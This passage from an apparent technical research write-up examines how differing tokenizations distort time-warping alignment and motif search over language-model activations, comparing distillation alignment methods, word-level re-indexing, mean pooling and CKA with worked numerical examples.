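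LoCoMotif also measures the minimum and maximum motif lengths in tokens, and its ranking of motifs depends on token counts. The ranking combines the average similarity along the paths with coverage, the share of the whole sequence that the motif's occurrences take up. A motif has higher coverage when its words split into more tokens, so it can rank higher because its words are rare.

### Where the similarity threshold comes from

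LoCoMotif derives its similarity threshold, τ, from the data. The user sets a strictness ρ, and at the default of 0.8, τ is the similarity that 80% of all pairs of steps fall below. Extra tokens add pairs, so they can change τ for the whole text.

A sequence of 100 whole words has 10,000 pairs of steps, and the top 20%, or 2,000 pairs, count as similar. Adding 50 word pieces that resemble nothing else raises the total to 22,500 pairs, of which 4,500 count as similar. Nearly all of those must be pairs of whole words, so the threshold now accepts about 45% of the whole-word pairs instead of 20%. If the pieces closely resembled one another instead, their pairs could fill part of the top 20% and make the threshold stricter for everything else.

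Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues found that ρ had a large effect when they tested the search on physiotherapy recordings. Each recording contained ten correct repetitions of an exercise, ten that were too fast and ten with too little movement, and the search had to separate the three types. It mixed them up when ρ was between 0.3 and 0.5, separated them when ρ was between 0.6 and 0.8, and found none of them at 0.9. The best F1 score with warping was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 without it.

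Separating the fast repetitions was a success there, because the patients had performed them wrongly. But it also shows that a search with warping can still sort occurrences by pace, at least when fast and slow movements also differ in other ways. On the token axis, the equivalent would be to put prompts with split words in one motif and those with whole words in another.

Long activation vectors cause a more basic problem. After z-normalization, two unrelated steps have an average squared distance of about 2 per dimension, or roughly 3,000 for a vector of 1,536 numbers. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round the exponential of −3,000 to 0. If more than 80% of pairs rounded to 0, τ would also be 0 and every pair would pass. A researcher would first have to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions or divide the squared distance by the number of dimensions. Reducing the vectors could also remove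 some of the variation that comes from word pieces, but it might remove the computation of interest too.

### Which settings help?

A variable length is better than a fixed one when token counts differ. Like LoCoMotif, *Inferring the Most Similar Variable-length Subsequences between Multidimensional Time Series* (2025) compares stretches of different lengths under DTW. *Panache* (2026) covers motif discovery at every window length L. Trying many values of L removes the need to guess one, but it wouldn't by itself match a four-token occurrence to a six-token one.

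Limiting where motifs can start and end seems more promising than limiting their length. *Steering the LoCoMotif* (2025) tested several kinds of prior knowledge. Constraining the start and end points helped most, raising F1 scores to 1 in most cases, while constraining length didn't improve the results. For text, a researcher could require motifs to start at the first token of a word and end at the last token of a word. This would prevent accidental matches like "batman", but it would help less than in the test, where the permitted points lay close to the true start and end points. It also wouldn't address word pieces in the middle of a motif, and it would exclude any real pattern that starts partway through a word.

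Another option is to avoid setting a distance threshold. Schäfer and Leser (2022), in *Motiflets*, argue that people have little intuition for how far apart two occurrences should be, and that small changes to the threshold can produce completely different motifs. In their method, the user instead specifies the number of occurrences, and the algorithm finds the set of that size whose members are closest together. In a pop song that repeats a riff 20 times, it found all 20, while the four rival methods missed some even with a threshold taken from the correct answer. A researcher who knows that ten prompts should share a computation could similarly search for a set of ten. But the method uses fixed windows without warping, and the ten closest windows might still be the ten with the same token counts.

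If the model merely holds a state, a researcher can collapse each run of repeated states into one before running DTW. Jain proved that this makes the comparison fully warping-invariant. In tests on 83 datasets, it classified sequences about as well as ordinary DTW, which did better by at least 1% on only four. Collapsing makes the held version of B identical to A but leaves the assembled version unchanged because no state in it repeats. Real activation vectors rarely repeat exactly either, so the researcher would need to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same. Collapsing also discards how long the model stayed in each state, so it can't be used to study tempo.

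Turning warping off prevents spurious alignments, but the search then misses any motif with an extra token in the middle. That may be acceptable for some data. When Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues tuned LoCoMotif on eleven datasets whose motifs had a fixed, known length, warping was the better choice for only two, one of gestures and one of heartbeats.

For words that the model assembles from pieces, the most direct remedy is a step pattern with longer jumps. Adding the moves (1,3) and (3,1) to LoCoMotif would let the path go straight from the first word of B to the finished second word at position 4. All four words would then match perfectly, for a score of 4, and C would stay at 3.37. But the same moves could skip two whole words anywhere in the text, including words where two computations differ. Restricting the jumps to the pieces of a single word would prevent this, but would require information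 about where each word ends. With that information, a researcher could also delete the intermediate pieces before searching.

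## How well does time warping match two tokenizations of the same text?

Measuring how often DTW correctly matches two tokenizations requires pairs of sequences whose correct match is already known, and a motif search over different prompts doesn't provide any. The nearest existing test comes from cross-tokenizer distillation. In distillation, a small language model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). If the two models come from different families, their tokenizers usually split the training text differently, so the training program has to work out which student positions correspond to which teacher positions. Some methods use DTW to do this.

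### Character positions as an answer key

Both models read the same text, and a tokenizer can report each token's character offsets, which are the positions where the token starts and ends in that text. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) aligns the two sequences using these offsets and not the activations. The procedure starts with two tokens that begin at the same character, then adds tokens to whichever side ends earlier until both sides end at the same character. If one tokenizer gives "120" and the other gives "1", "2" and "0", the procedure groups all three digit tokens with "120".

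They also counted the kinds of group this produced:

| Teacher → student | One token to one | One token to several | Several to several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Llama-3.2-1B | 98.17% | 1.77% | 0.06% |
| Phi-4-mini → Llama-3.2-1B | 97.05% | 2.32% | 0.63% |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma3-1B | 90.55% | 7.87% | 1.58% |
| Phi-4-mini → Gemma3-1B | 89.75% | 8.81% | 1.44% |

Most of the text needs no local stretching. For the first pair of models, an alignment that got every one-to-one group right and all the rest wrong would still score 98%. An overall score would therefore be a poor measure of how well an alignment handles split words, and a useful test would have to score the unequal groups separately.

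Offsets match groups of tokens, so when one token's vector corresponds to three, a researcher still has to choose which of the three to compare it with. The last is the natural choice because the word-level representation forms there.

### Warping the token strings

Early distillation methods that used DTW matched tokens by their spelling. One of them, MinED, compares two tokens by their edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation with Contextual Dynamical Mapping* that this can mismatch short tokens. Suppose the word "a" appears near "apple", and one tokenizer splits "apple" into "appl" and "e" while the other keeps it whole. Turning "e" into "a" takes one change and turning it into "apple" takes four, so DTW may match "e" to "a" instead of "apple".

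Their own method, Contextual Dynamic Mapping (CDM), multiplies the edit distance by a weight for each token:

cost(i, j) = wᵢ × wⱼ × edit distance(i, j), where w = C × sigmoid(φ(H)) + C

H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position, which is high when the model is uncertain. φ rescales the entropies to between 0 and 1, and C is 3. The formula therefore penalizes matching two ambiguous tokens more than matching two clear ones.

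Chen and colleagues expect this to correct the "apple" example, but the published formula doesn't seem strong enough. It gives weights between 4.5 and about 5.2. The weight of "e" is the same whichever token it is matched to, so the weights can change the comparison by only about 15%, while the edit distances differ fourfold. The weights can change which match is chosen only when the edit distances are much closer than that.

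Even so, the weights improved the alignment. When Chen and colleagues aligned 3,000 sentences, the matched spans had exactly the same text 78.31% of the time with plain edit distance and 82.20% with the entropy weights. This is the nearest thing to a direct score for DTW on two tokenizations. With the weights, more than one span pair in six still had different text, although the algorithm had access to the spelling. In one example, one tokenizer split "Ant-Man" into "Ant" and "-Man", and the other split it into "Ant", "-" and "Man". CDM matched "Ant" to "Ant" plus "-", and "-Man" to "Man".

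The score compares the text of matched spans, not their character offsets, so a match between different occurrences of a repeated word could count as correct. Some correct matches might also count as wrong because tokenizers mark spaces differently.

The errors do seem to affect the student. With Phi3-mini teaching Qwen2-0.5B, removing the entropy weights lowered the average score on five instruction-following tests from 25.10 to 23.87, slightly below the 24.07 that the student reached by ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher. (The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers.)

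### Warping the hidden states

*DWA-KD* is closer to a search over activations because it aligns vectors instead of strings. It compares the two models' token embeddings and their final hidden states, measuring the distance between two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity.

It uses soft-DTW, which replaces the minimum in the usual DTW recurrence with

softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −γ log(e^(−a₁/γ) + … + e^(−aₙ/γ))

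An ordinary minimum can switch abruptly from one path to another, which makes it awkward to use in training. The softmin changes smoothly and approaches the ordinary minimum as γ approaches 0. At larger γ, it blends many paths, so it doesn't give a single warping path whose slope a researcher could read as a speed.

The blending also lowers the result. With γ = 1, the softmin of 0, 1 and 1 is about −0.55, which is below all three. A sequence can therefore have a negative soft-DTW distance from itself. To correct for this, DWA-KD subtracts the average of the two self-distances:

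D(X, Y) = s(X, Y) − ½[s(X, X) + s(Y, Y)]

where s is the soft-DTW score. Identical sequences now get exactly 0. But this correction doesn't remove the cost of extra word pieces. As γ approaches 0, both self-distances disappear and D becomes the ordinary DTW distance, which still counts every unmatched piece.

DWA-KD also discourages paths that stray too far, using a band that adapts to each student token. For student token i, in a text with S student tokens and T teacher tokens, the centre and half-width of the band are

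cᵢ = 0.7 × (attention-weighted average teacher position) + 0.3 × i × T/S

wᵢ = 5 + 2Hᵢ

The attention comes from a learned layer that estimates which teacher tokens correspond to each student token, and Hᵢ is the entropy of that attention. Matches outside the band are still allowed, but each adds a penalty of 1.

Suppose the student has 10 tokens and the teacher has 15. Student token 4 would be at position 6 on the straight diagonal. If its attention falls entirely on teacher token 8, the band is centred at 7.4 and covers teacher tokens 3 to 12. If its attention is spread evenly over all 15 tokens, the half-width grows to about 10.4 and the band covers the whole text. So on short texts the band may hardly restrict the path, and even at its narrowest it is far wider than a two- or three-token word needs.

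The ablation experiments add the parts of the method one at a time to DSKD, an earlier method that translates between the two models' vector spaces. These are the average ROUGE-L scores on four test sets:

| Training method | Qwen1.5-1.8B → GPT-2 (120M) | Mistral-7B → TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| DSKD | 16.68 | 23.54 |
| DSKD + warping | 17.30 | 23.71 |
| DSKD + warping with band | 17.25 | 24.11 |
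| DSKD + token weights | 17.23 | 24.28 |
| DSKD + token weights + warping with band | 17.50 | 25.03 |
| Full DWA-KD | 17.68 | 25.06 |

The token weights are separate from the alignment and focus training on the more informative tokens. Adding the warping term improved the score in every comparison, but by only 0.17 to 0.75 points. The band helped one student and made almost no difference to the other.

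Learned projections make this matching problem easier. The teacher's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the student's, so a trained linear map converts them before DTW compares them. Training can lower the DTW distance by adjusting this map and the student, which may bring vectors together even where the path pairs the wrong tokens. A researcher comparing two recordings of one fixed model couldn't rely on such adjustments, but also wouldn't need to convert between two vector spaces.

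### Matching text boundaries instead

Other methods skip warping and compare the models only where their token boundaries coincide. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same chunk of text. A model's probability for a chunk is the product of its probabilities for the chunk's tokens. If one model reads the number 120 as a single token and the other reads it as three, approximate likelihood matching (ALM) would compare the first model's probability for "120" with the product of the second's probabilities for "1", "2" and "0", and train the student to reduce the difference.

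Even when token boundaries are perfectly aligned, two models' activation vectors could differ because tokenization gives the models different information about the text. If a tokenizer has a token for "World", a model that reads the token "Worl" can infer that the next letter isn't "d", because the tokenizer would then have used the longer token. A model that reads single bytes can't infer this. ALM corrects for the difference by multiplying each chunk's probability by the probability that a space or other word boundary comes next. In short training runs, this correction raised average benchmark scores from 54.1 to 55.5 when Gemma 2 2B switched to Qwen2's tokenizer, and from 43.2 to 45.3 when Llama 3.2 3B switched to bytes.

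Minixhofer and colleagues also tried making the hidden states similar at the ends of matching chunks. This lowered the Gemma average from 55.5 to 55.0 but raised the Llama average from 45.3 to 47.0. The experiment is the closest counterpart to DWA-KD's hidden-state term that uses a known alignment instead of time warping, but neither study tested both kinds of alignment under the same loss.

Methods differ in how strictly they match token boundaries. *ACTD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each student position with the nearest teacher boundary, without moving backwards, so the two boundaries needn't coincide. *SimpleOPD* (2026) pairs only tokens that start and end at the same characters. It leaves partly overlapping tokens unmatched because there is no unique way to divide one token's probability among several.

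### Does a better student mean a better alignment?

Minixhofer and colleagues compared ALM directly with MinED, the method that warps token strings. In the first four rows below, the student is a copy of the teacher with a new tokenizer, which removes most of the other differences between the two models. In the last, a maths-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters teaches Gemma 2 2B. The scores are averages over each set of benchmarks:

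| Transfer | Fine-tuning only | MinED | ALM | ALM + fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → Qwen2 tokenizer | 51.6 | 53.0 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B → bytes | 46.5 | 47.1 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B → Qwen2 tokenizer | 55.7 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B → bytes | 52.6 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| Maths teacher → Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 |

MinED always includes ordinary fine-tuning, so the last column is the fairer comparison, and ALM did better there every time. But the two methods also differ in what they compare after aligning the tokens. MinED maps tokens between the vocabularies by spelling, so poor vocabulary matches could have hurt its results even where it aligned the positions correctly.

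The DWA-KD experiments ranked the methods the other way round. With Qwen1.5-1.8B as the teacher and the smallest GPT-2 model as the student, ALM averaged 16.01, MinED 16.40 and DWA-KD 17.68. This doesn't show that warping aligned the text better either, because DSKD without any warping term also beat ALM, with 16.68. Adding DWA-KD's components to a newer version of DSKD raised the average only from 17.78 to 17.89.

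Zhang and colleagues tested boundary matching with three DeepSeek teachers and a Qwen3-1.7B student. Their method averaged 26.9% to 27.8% on maths problems, compared with 20.6% to 21.6% for ALM. They had no DTW baseline and didn't test their alignment step separately from their new loss. ULD, an older method, also beat ALM with all three teachers, averaging 22.9% to 24.5%. In its published form, ULD pairs student and teacher positions by index until the shorter sequence ends. If Zhang and colleagues ran it that way, a method with almost no alignment produced better students than ALM, which matches the text exactly.

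Student scores are a poor measure of alignment, and the clearest evidence comes from experiments that held the alignment fixed. Yang and colleagues used the same character offsets for every method in their *CSD* comparison. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-1B as the student, average student scores still ranged from 29.18 for ULD to 33.84 for their own method. The loss function alone can therefore produce gaps of several points, larger than the gap between MinED and ALM in most of the transfers above.

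As of October 2026, no published study appears to have scored DTW paths over activations against character offsets. The test would need little new work, because DWA-KD already computes the distances between the two models' hidden states, and the offsets show which positions cover the same text. A researcher could run ordinary DTW on those distances and measure how much of the path falls on the correct pairs, with a separate score for words that only one tokenizer splits.

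Even a high score would not show that DTW can align different prompts. Two tokenizations of the same text start and end together, and most of their tokens match one to one. A motif search has to find where each occurrence begins and ends, and the words in one occurrence may have no counterparts in another.

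## What happens when activations are re-indexed by word?

Re-indexing by word replaces the token axis with an axis that has one step per word. "Thanks" then takes one step whether the tokenizer produced one token or three. The researcher has to decide where words begin and end, and which single vector will represent a word that spans several tokens.

### From tokens to words

The procedure starts from the character offsets that a tokenizer can report. If the tokenizer splits "thanks for the help" into "tha", "n", "ks", " for", " the" and " help", these tokens cover characters 0–3, 3–4, 4–6, 6–10, 10–14 and 14–19. The researcher then divides the text into words by a rule that doesn't depend on the tokens, which puts the four words at 0–6, 7–10, 11–14 and 15–19.

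Each token belongs to the word whose characters it covers, ignoring spaces, so the first three tokens all belong to "thanks". Reducing each word's vectors to a single vector leaves four steps, the same number as in the canonical version. DTW or a motif search can then run on the reduced sequences. The researcher should save the number of tokens in each word separately, because the reduced sequence doesn't contain this information.

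A common shortcut is to start a new word at every token that begins with a space. This fails for ".factorial" in code, where the name begins inside a token, and for languages that don't use spaces.

### Text that doesn't divide neatly into words

Tokens sometimes cross the boundaries a researcher wants to draw. In most of these cases, the researcher can represent each unit by the vector of the token that contains its last character. In ".factorial", which splits into ".factor" and "ial", the name gets the vector for "ial". In ". factorial", it gets the vector for " factorial". Both versions then have one step for the name.

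It is safest to treat punctuation as a separate step. If the full stop in "help." were grouped with the word, the vector at the full stop would represent "help" there, while the word's own vector would represent it elsewhere. If punctuation is separate, two prompts that differ by a comma will differ by one step. Dropping punctuation would remove that difference, but it would also remove whatever the model computes at those positions, and Liu and Ding's results suggest that punctuation helps to mark sentence boundaries.

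Hyphenated words are easier to treat as single words, because each then counts as one step with any tokenizer. A rule that split at the hyphen would divide "Ant-Man" into three units, but some tokenizers split it into only two tokens.

Numbers should likewise keep their commas and decimal points, so that 12345 and 12,345 both take one step. "Twelve thousand three hundred and forty-five" still takes six steps, so the word axis removes differences in digit grouping but not the difference between digits and words. It's also unclear whether the last group of digits holds the whole number, since the main experiments on detokenization used words and names.

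For code, the natural unit is the whole identifier. "input_clipboard" and "inputClipboard" then take one step each, although the first is three tokens and the second is two. The drawback is that a long descriptive name gets only one step, the same as "x".

Chinese, Japanese and Thai text must first be split into words by a separate program, and where it places the word boundaries affects the measurement. A single token can also cover several of these words, as can happen in English with tokenizers that merge across spaces. The words would then share one vector, and repeating it for each word would create an artificial pause in the sequence. Merging the words into one step avoids the pause, provided the researcher merges the same words in every prompt.

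Even a perfect division into words wouldn't make step counts comparable across languages. The Inuktitut word for "They wanted to catch a walrus" would take one step, while the English sentence would take six.

### Choosing one vector per word

The constructed example from the motif search shows how much the choice of vector matters. Prompt A had the states (0, 1, 0, 2), and B split A's second word into three tokens, with the states 1, 1, 1 (held) or 3, 2, 1 (assembled). Prompt C, a different computation, was at a DTW distance of 1 from A. After re-indexing, the distances from A to B are:

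| Vector kept for the split word | B, state held | B, word assembled |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 5 |

The assembled version of B ranks ahead of C only with the last vector. It ties with C when using the mean and ranks behind C with the other three.

The vector at a word's first token can't contain anything about the rest of the word, so it mostly preserves the context before the word and the identity of that token.

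Taking the mean of a word's token activations uses every token, but it mixes the activation at the last token, which reflects the whole word, with earlier ones that reflect only part of it. The sum points in the same direction as the mean, so cosine similarity gives the same result for both. The sum is also larger for words with more tokens, which affects Euclidean distance.

The maximum takes the highest value in each dimension, so the result may be a vector that the model didn't produce at any position. It also rises with the number of tokens. If the values were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, their expected maximum would be 0 for one token and about 0.85 for three.

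Kaplan and colleagues compared last-token vectors with averages when they added single-token entries for words to Llama 2-7B's vocabulary. Entries built from last-token vectors barely changed the model's accuracy, but averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces lowered it from 52.2% to 47.3% on English Wikipedia text and from 53.5% to 21.1% on Arabic Wikipedia text. The averaged embeddings came from before the first layer, so the experiment doesn't show how well an average of later vectors would work.

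### Where the last vector is reliable

The last-subword vector is useful only at layers where the model has assembled the word. In Llama 2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues decoded naturally split words most successfully at layers 5 to 7 and artificially split words at around layer 15. Their success declined at later layers, where they suggest the vector starts to represent a prediction of the next token.

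Kaplan and colleagues could decode some words only outside the layers that worked best overall, so no single layer suits every word. A researcher who uses one layer for the whole search will include some words at a layer that suits them poorly.

The lower layer limit matters more than the upper one, because a word that is still unfinished at layer 2 is a poor match for a finished one. At a late layer, the vectors for both versions have moved towards predicting the next token but may still match, as Busigin and Pinter's well-assembled split words did at layer 30. The starting layer has to be later for models that assemble words more slowly, such as GPT-2 XL.

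Re-indexing by word can't correct the vector when the model combines a word's tokens poorly. "Show" plus "n" would take one step, as "shown" does, but the vectors would still differ. Misspellings often cause this problem. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced small typos, the last token's vector matched the correctly spelled word at most about 40% of the time.

### How reading researchers combine tokens

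Researchers who compare language models with human readers need word-level measures too, because eye trackers usually give a reading time for each word. Their most common measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word. For a word with several tokens, they add the surprisals:

surprisal(word) = −log p(t₁ | context) − log p(t₂ | context, t₁) − …

Token surprisals are summed to get a word's surprisal because the word's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. If "ad" has a surprisal of 6 bits and "vanced" has 1 bit, "advanced" has 7 bits. An average would give 3.5 bits and make the split word look easier to predict than it was. As in ALM, the sum also needs a correction for the probability that the word ends after its last token.

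The precedent doesn't carry over to activations. Studies that predict brain responses from a model's vectors also have to reduce a word split into several tokens to one vector, and they commonly use the last token's vector or the mean. But no rule of probability determines which is right or justifies adding the vectors.

### Why averages of unrelated words look alike

The small example used single numbers, so it doesn't show a problem with the mean. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) starts from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to share a common direction. It treats each vector as a shared part μ plus random noise. Averaging n vectors leaves μ unchanged but divides the average squared length of the noise by n, so the means of larger pools lie closer to μ and to one another.

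For two unrelated pools of m and n vectors, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r/n))

where r is the noise energy of a single vector divided by the squared length of μ. The numerator is 1 because the noise in the two pools is unrelated and only the shared part contributes to their overlap. The denominator accounts for the noise that remains in each pool.

With r = 1 and unrelated content, the expected similarity is 0.50 between two single vectors, 0.61 between one vector and an average of three, and 0.75 between two averages of three.

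Differences in token count matter more for words than for long texts. With r = 1, averaging 100 vectors on one side and 300 on the other gives 0.993, while averaging 100 on both gives 0.990. Most of the change happens over the first few vectors, where token counts per word vary.

The same model can be extended to a true match. Suppose the last of n pieces has exactly the whole word's vector and the other pieces add unrelated noise. The similarity between the whole word and the average of its pieces is then √((1 + r/n)/(1 + r)). With r = 1, this gives:

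| Pieces | Whole word and its own split version | Two unrelated split words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Once words are split into four or more tokens, two unrelated words look more alike than a word and its own split version. A search over averaged vectors could therefore still group rare words together because they have many tokens, even though re-indexing gives the axis one step per word.

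Subtracting the shared vector first gives unrelated words an expected similarity of about 0, however many pieces they have. But a whole word and its split version would have a similarity of 1/√n for n pieces, or 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five, so true matches would still get weaker as the token count rose.

These numbers probably overstate the effect. Mitra and Kumar assume that the vectors in a pool are independent draws, but the pieces of a word share a context, and the vectors of later pieces depend partly on earlier pieces. If the noise in any two pieces has a correlation of c, pooling n pieces reduces the noise only as much as pooling n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones would. With c = 0.5, three pieces count as 1.5, and the similarity between two unrelated three-piece words falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The true correlation would have to be measured for each model and layer.

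### Evidence from code models

Mitra and Kumar tested for a length effect with 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. In the middle layers of four code models, they averaged the vectors over each whole program and compared the averages by cosine similarity. For each problem they calculated Python proximity, which is another language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the remaining languages. They also calculated a length ratio, which is the smaller token count divided by the larger.

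| Model | Variance in Python proximity explained by length ratio |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 72% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 75% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52% |

Adding syntax tree depth and the share of tokens the programs had in common explained at most one more percentage point of the variance. The effect was weaker in ordinary language. For Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% between English and German.

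The correlation is strong, but Mitra and Kumar's explanation contradicts their formula. They say Python's short programs inflate its similarity to other languages, whereas the formula implies that short programs reduce it, because smaller pools contain more noise. With r = 1, a 50-token Python program and a 100-token Java program would have a similarity of 0.985, while two 100-token programs would have 0.990.

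Their regression is consistent with the formula. Python proximity was higher when the length ratio was closer to 1, so it was lower when Python was much shorter. Python's shortness therefore can't be what makes it look central.

They also tested the formula on random vectors, with one sequence fixed at 100 vectors and the other ranging from 100 to about 333. With these settings, r is about 41, and the formula predicts that similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.79 as the second sequence gets longer. Similarity is therefore highest when the lengths are least equal, the reverse of the code result. The formula allows both patterns because it depends on the two lengths, not on their ratio. But the simulation can't show that averaging caused the correlation in the code models, because programs of very different lengths may also differ more in content.

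Mitra and Kumar describe the effect as proportional to anisotropy, which is another reversal. Stronger anisotropy means a larger shared part, which makes r smaller. In the formula, the gap between single vectors and averages of three is widest when r is about 1.7 and shrinks when r is much smaller or much larger.

This undermines their account of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When they averaged CLIP's vectors, caption length explained less than 1% of the variance in similarity. They attribute this to weak anisotropy and a small r, but weak anisotropy would make r large. When they used only the vector at the caption's final token, as CLIP normally does, length explained 21% of the variance. Using only the last vector avoids the averaging problem but doesn't guarantee that the result is independent of length, because attention can bring context into that vector.

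Better evidence that length matters comes from Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*. They averaged vectors over 7,735 solutions in eleven programming languages, with mean lengths from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Languages that differed more in length were less similar, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.49 in magnitude. When they compared each language with English problem descriptions, the correlation with program length was 0.88 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It was below 0.25 in StarEncoder, a smaller model that reads code in both directions.

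Diera and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the mean vector and keeping only programs of 200 to 800 characters. The length filter reduced the spread in average length from sixfold to 1.6-fold. After these changes, no language was consistently central across the three models. Matching lengths is practical for programs, but doing the same for words would mean keeping only those with the same number of tokens.

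### Does CKA solve the problem?

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing the averaged cosine with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole sets of vectors without averaging them. They put the vectors from one text in the rows of a table X and those from the other in a table Y, then calculate

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high when tokens that resemble each other in one text correspond to tokens that resemble each other in the other.

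In CodeLlama-7B, switching to CKA reduced the variance in Python proximity explained by the three predictors from 72% to 13%, and the standardized coefficient for length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. Mitra and Kumar report this change of sign for only one model. In the same model, length ratio explained less than 0.1% of the variance in the CKA similarities themselves, so the negative relationship depends on how Mitra and Kumar defined Python proximity.

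The main obstacle to a motif search is that X and Y must have the same number of rows, in corresponding order. Mitra and Kumar used only tokens with the same spelling in both texts, which excludes many of the tokens that make the lengths differ. For example, if one text has "120" as a single token and the other has "1", "2" and "0", all four are excluded. Part of CKA's apparent independence from length may come from this selection.

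On a word axis, a researcher could pair the words of two eight-word windows in order and calculate CKA between them. But this step-by-step comparison would miss a motif with an extra word in the middle. To allow for warping, the researcher would need to know which words correspond before calculating the score.

High CKA scores are also hard to interpret when there are few rows. Mitra and Kumar required only three shared tokens, while each vector in CodeLlama-7B has 4,096 numbers. Random vectors that long are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so any three form almost the same shape as any other three, and two unrelated sets of three would score about 0.999. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions, which should lower this baseline, but the baseline still casts doubt on treating Mistral-7B's score of 0.9997 as evidence that English and French representations converge.

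It is also unclear whether Mitra and Kumar centred the activations. Standard CKA first subtracts each column's mean, which removes the shared vector. They write that their version is not translation-invariant, which suggests they left this step out. If so, a large shared vector could push the score towards 1 by itself.

They also claim that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear change to the vectors. For linear CKA, this is true of rotations and of scaling all dimensions equally, but not in general. Suppose X and Y are the same table with two centred, perpendicular columns of length 1, so their CKA is 1. Tripling one column of X is an invertible change, but it lowers the CKA to 10 / (√82 × √2), or about 0.78. A few dimensions with very large values can therefore dominate the comparison.

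### What the earlier studies measured

Mitra and Kumar argue that the averaged cosine casts doubt on four earlier studies, two about whether multilingual models work through English and two about code models and Python. Most of the main evidence in those studies came from other methods.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt. In Llama 2's middle layers, the English version of the correct next word often appeared before the Chinese one. This method reads a single vector, so averaging can't have produced the result.

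Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also used the logit lens. They added causal tests, such as steering a model's output by adding vectors to its activations. Steering generally worked best with vectors built from English text. They acknowledge that differences in token count complicate comparisons between languages, and they needed workarounds for methods that operate token by token.

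Mitra and Kumar's reference list gives titles for the two code studies that don't match the likely papers, so the identification is probable but not certain. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens and an alignment score. The score uses averages that weight tokens by position, and counts how often a program's closest match in another language solves the same problem. Python aligned less well with other languages than most did, which is evidence against Python as a hub, although length could influence these rankings.

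Only Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, compared plain averages by cosine similarity. They concluded that middle layers represent code in a way that depends little on the programming language, not that those layers resemble Python. Token counts could directly affect one of their tests, in which they replaced the variable names in a function with random strings of two to seven characters and found that similarity to the original was highest in the middle layers. Random strings usually take more tokens than familiar names, so the two averages probably covered different numbers of vectors. The peak in the middle may still be real, because Diera and colleagues found that unrelated programs were least similar around the middle layers of CodeLlama-7B, so a shared direction would add least to the score there. However, Yin and colleagues tested two other models.

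### What a word axis discards

Re-indexing activations by word can remove false differences in speed, but it can also hide real computation. If a researcher keeps only the last vector of a name such as "Eiffel Tower", they can't tell whether the model guessed the name early or identified it only at the end. They also lose the vectors for the middle tokens, which help pass information along the word.

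Arithmetic is a clearer case. Grouping digits from the right nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy, but when activations are indexed by word, each number takes one step however its digits are grouped. A difference might still appear in the last vector or in later words, but re-indexing would remove the positions where the model processed the separate groups.

Re-indexing by word also changes what tempo means. If a model needs and uses extra positions to work out a rare name, the name still counts as one step on the word axis. A slope of 2 now means that a stage lasted for twice as many words, so slow processing within a word doesn't show up unless it continues into the next word.

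Re-indexing also happens after the activations are computed, so it can't change them. Like DTW, it can't restore any context that faded because splitting a word into more tokens moved earlier text further away.

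## Can characters or semantic units serve as the axis?

A word axis still depends on where the researcher draws word boundaries, and it gives a number written in digits fewer steps than the same number written in words. The researcher could instead use smaller units, characters, or larger ones, phrases that play the same role in different prompts.

### Spreading tokens over characters

A character axis has one step per character. A token-based model computes one vector per token, so the researcher has to spread each vector over the characters in its token. The simplest way is to repeat the vector at each character. If "thanks" is one token, its vector fills six steps. If the tokenizer splits it into "tha", "n" and "ks", their vectors fill three, one and two steps respectively.

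The researcher can also interpolate, by placing each vector at its token's last character and drawing a straight line from one vector to the next. If one token ends at character a and the next ends at character b, the value at a character p between them is

h(p) = h(a) + [(p − a) / (b − a)] × [h(b) − h(a)]

A four-letter token that changes the state from 0 to 1 would then give the steps 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

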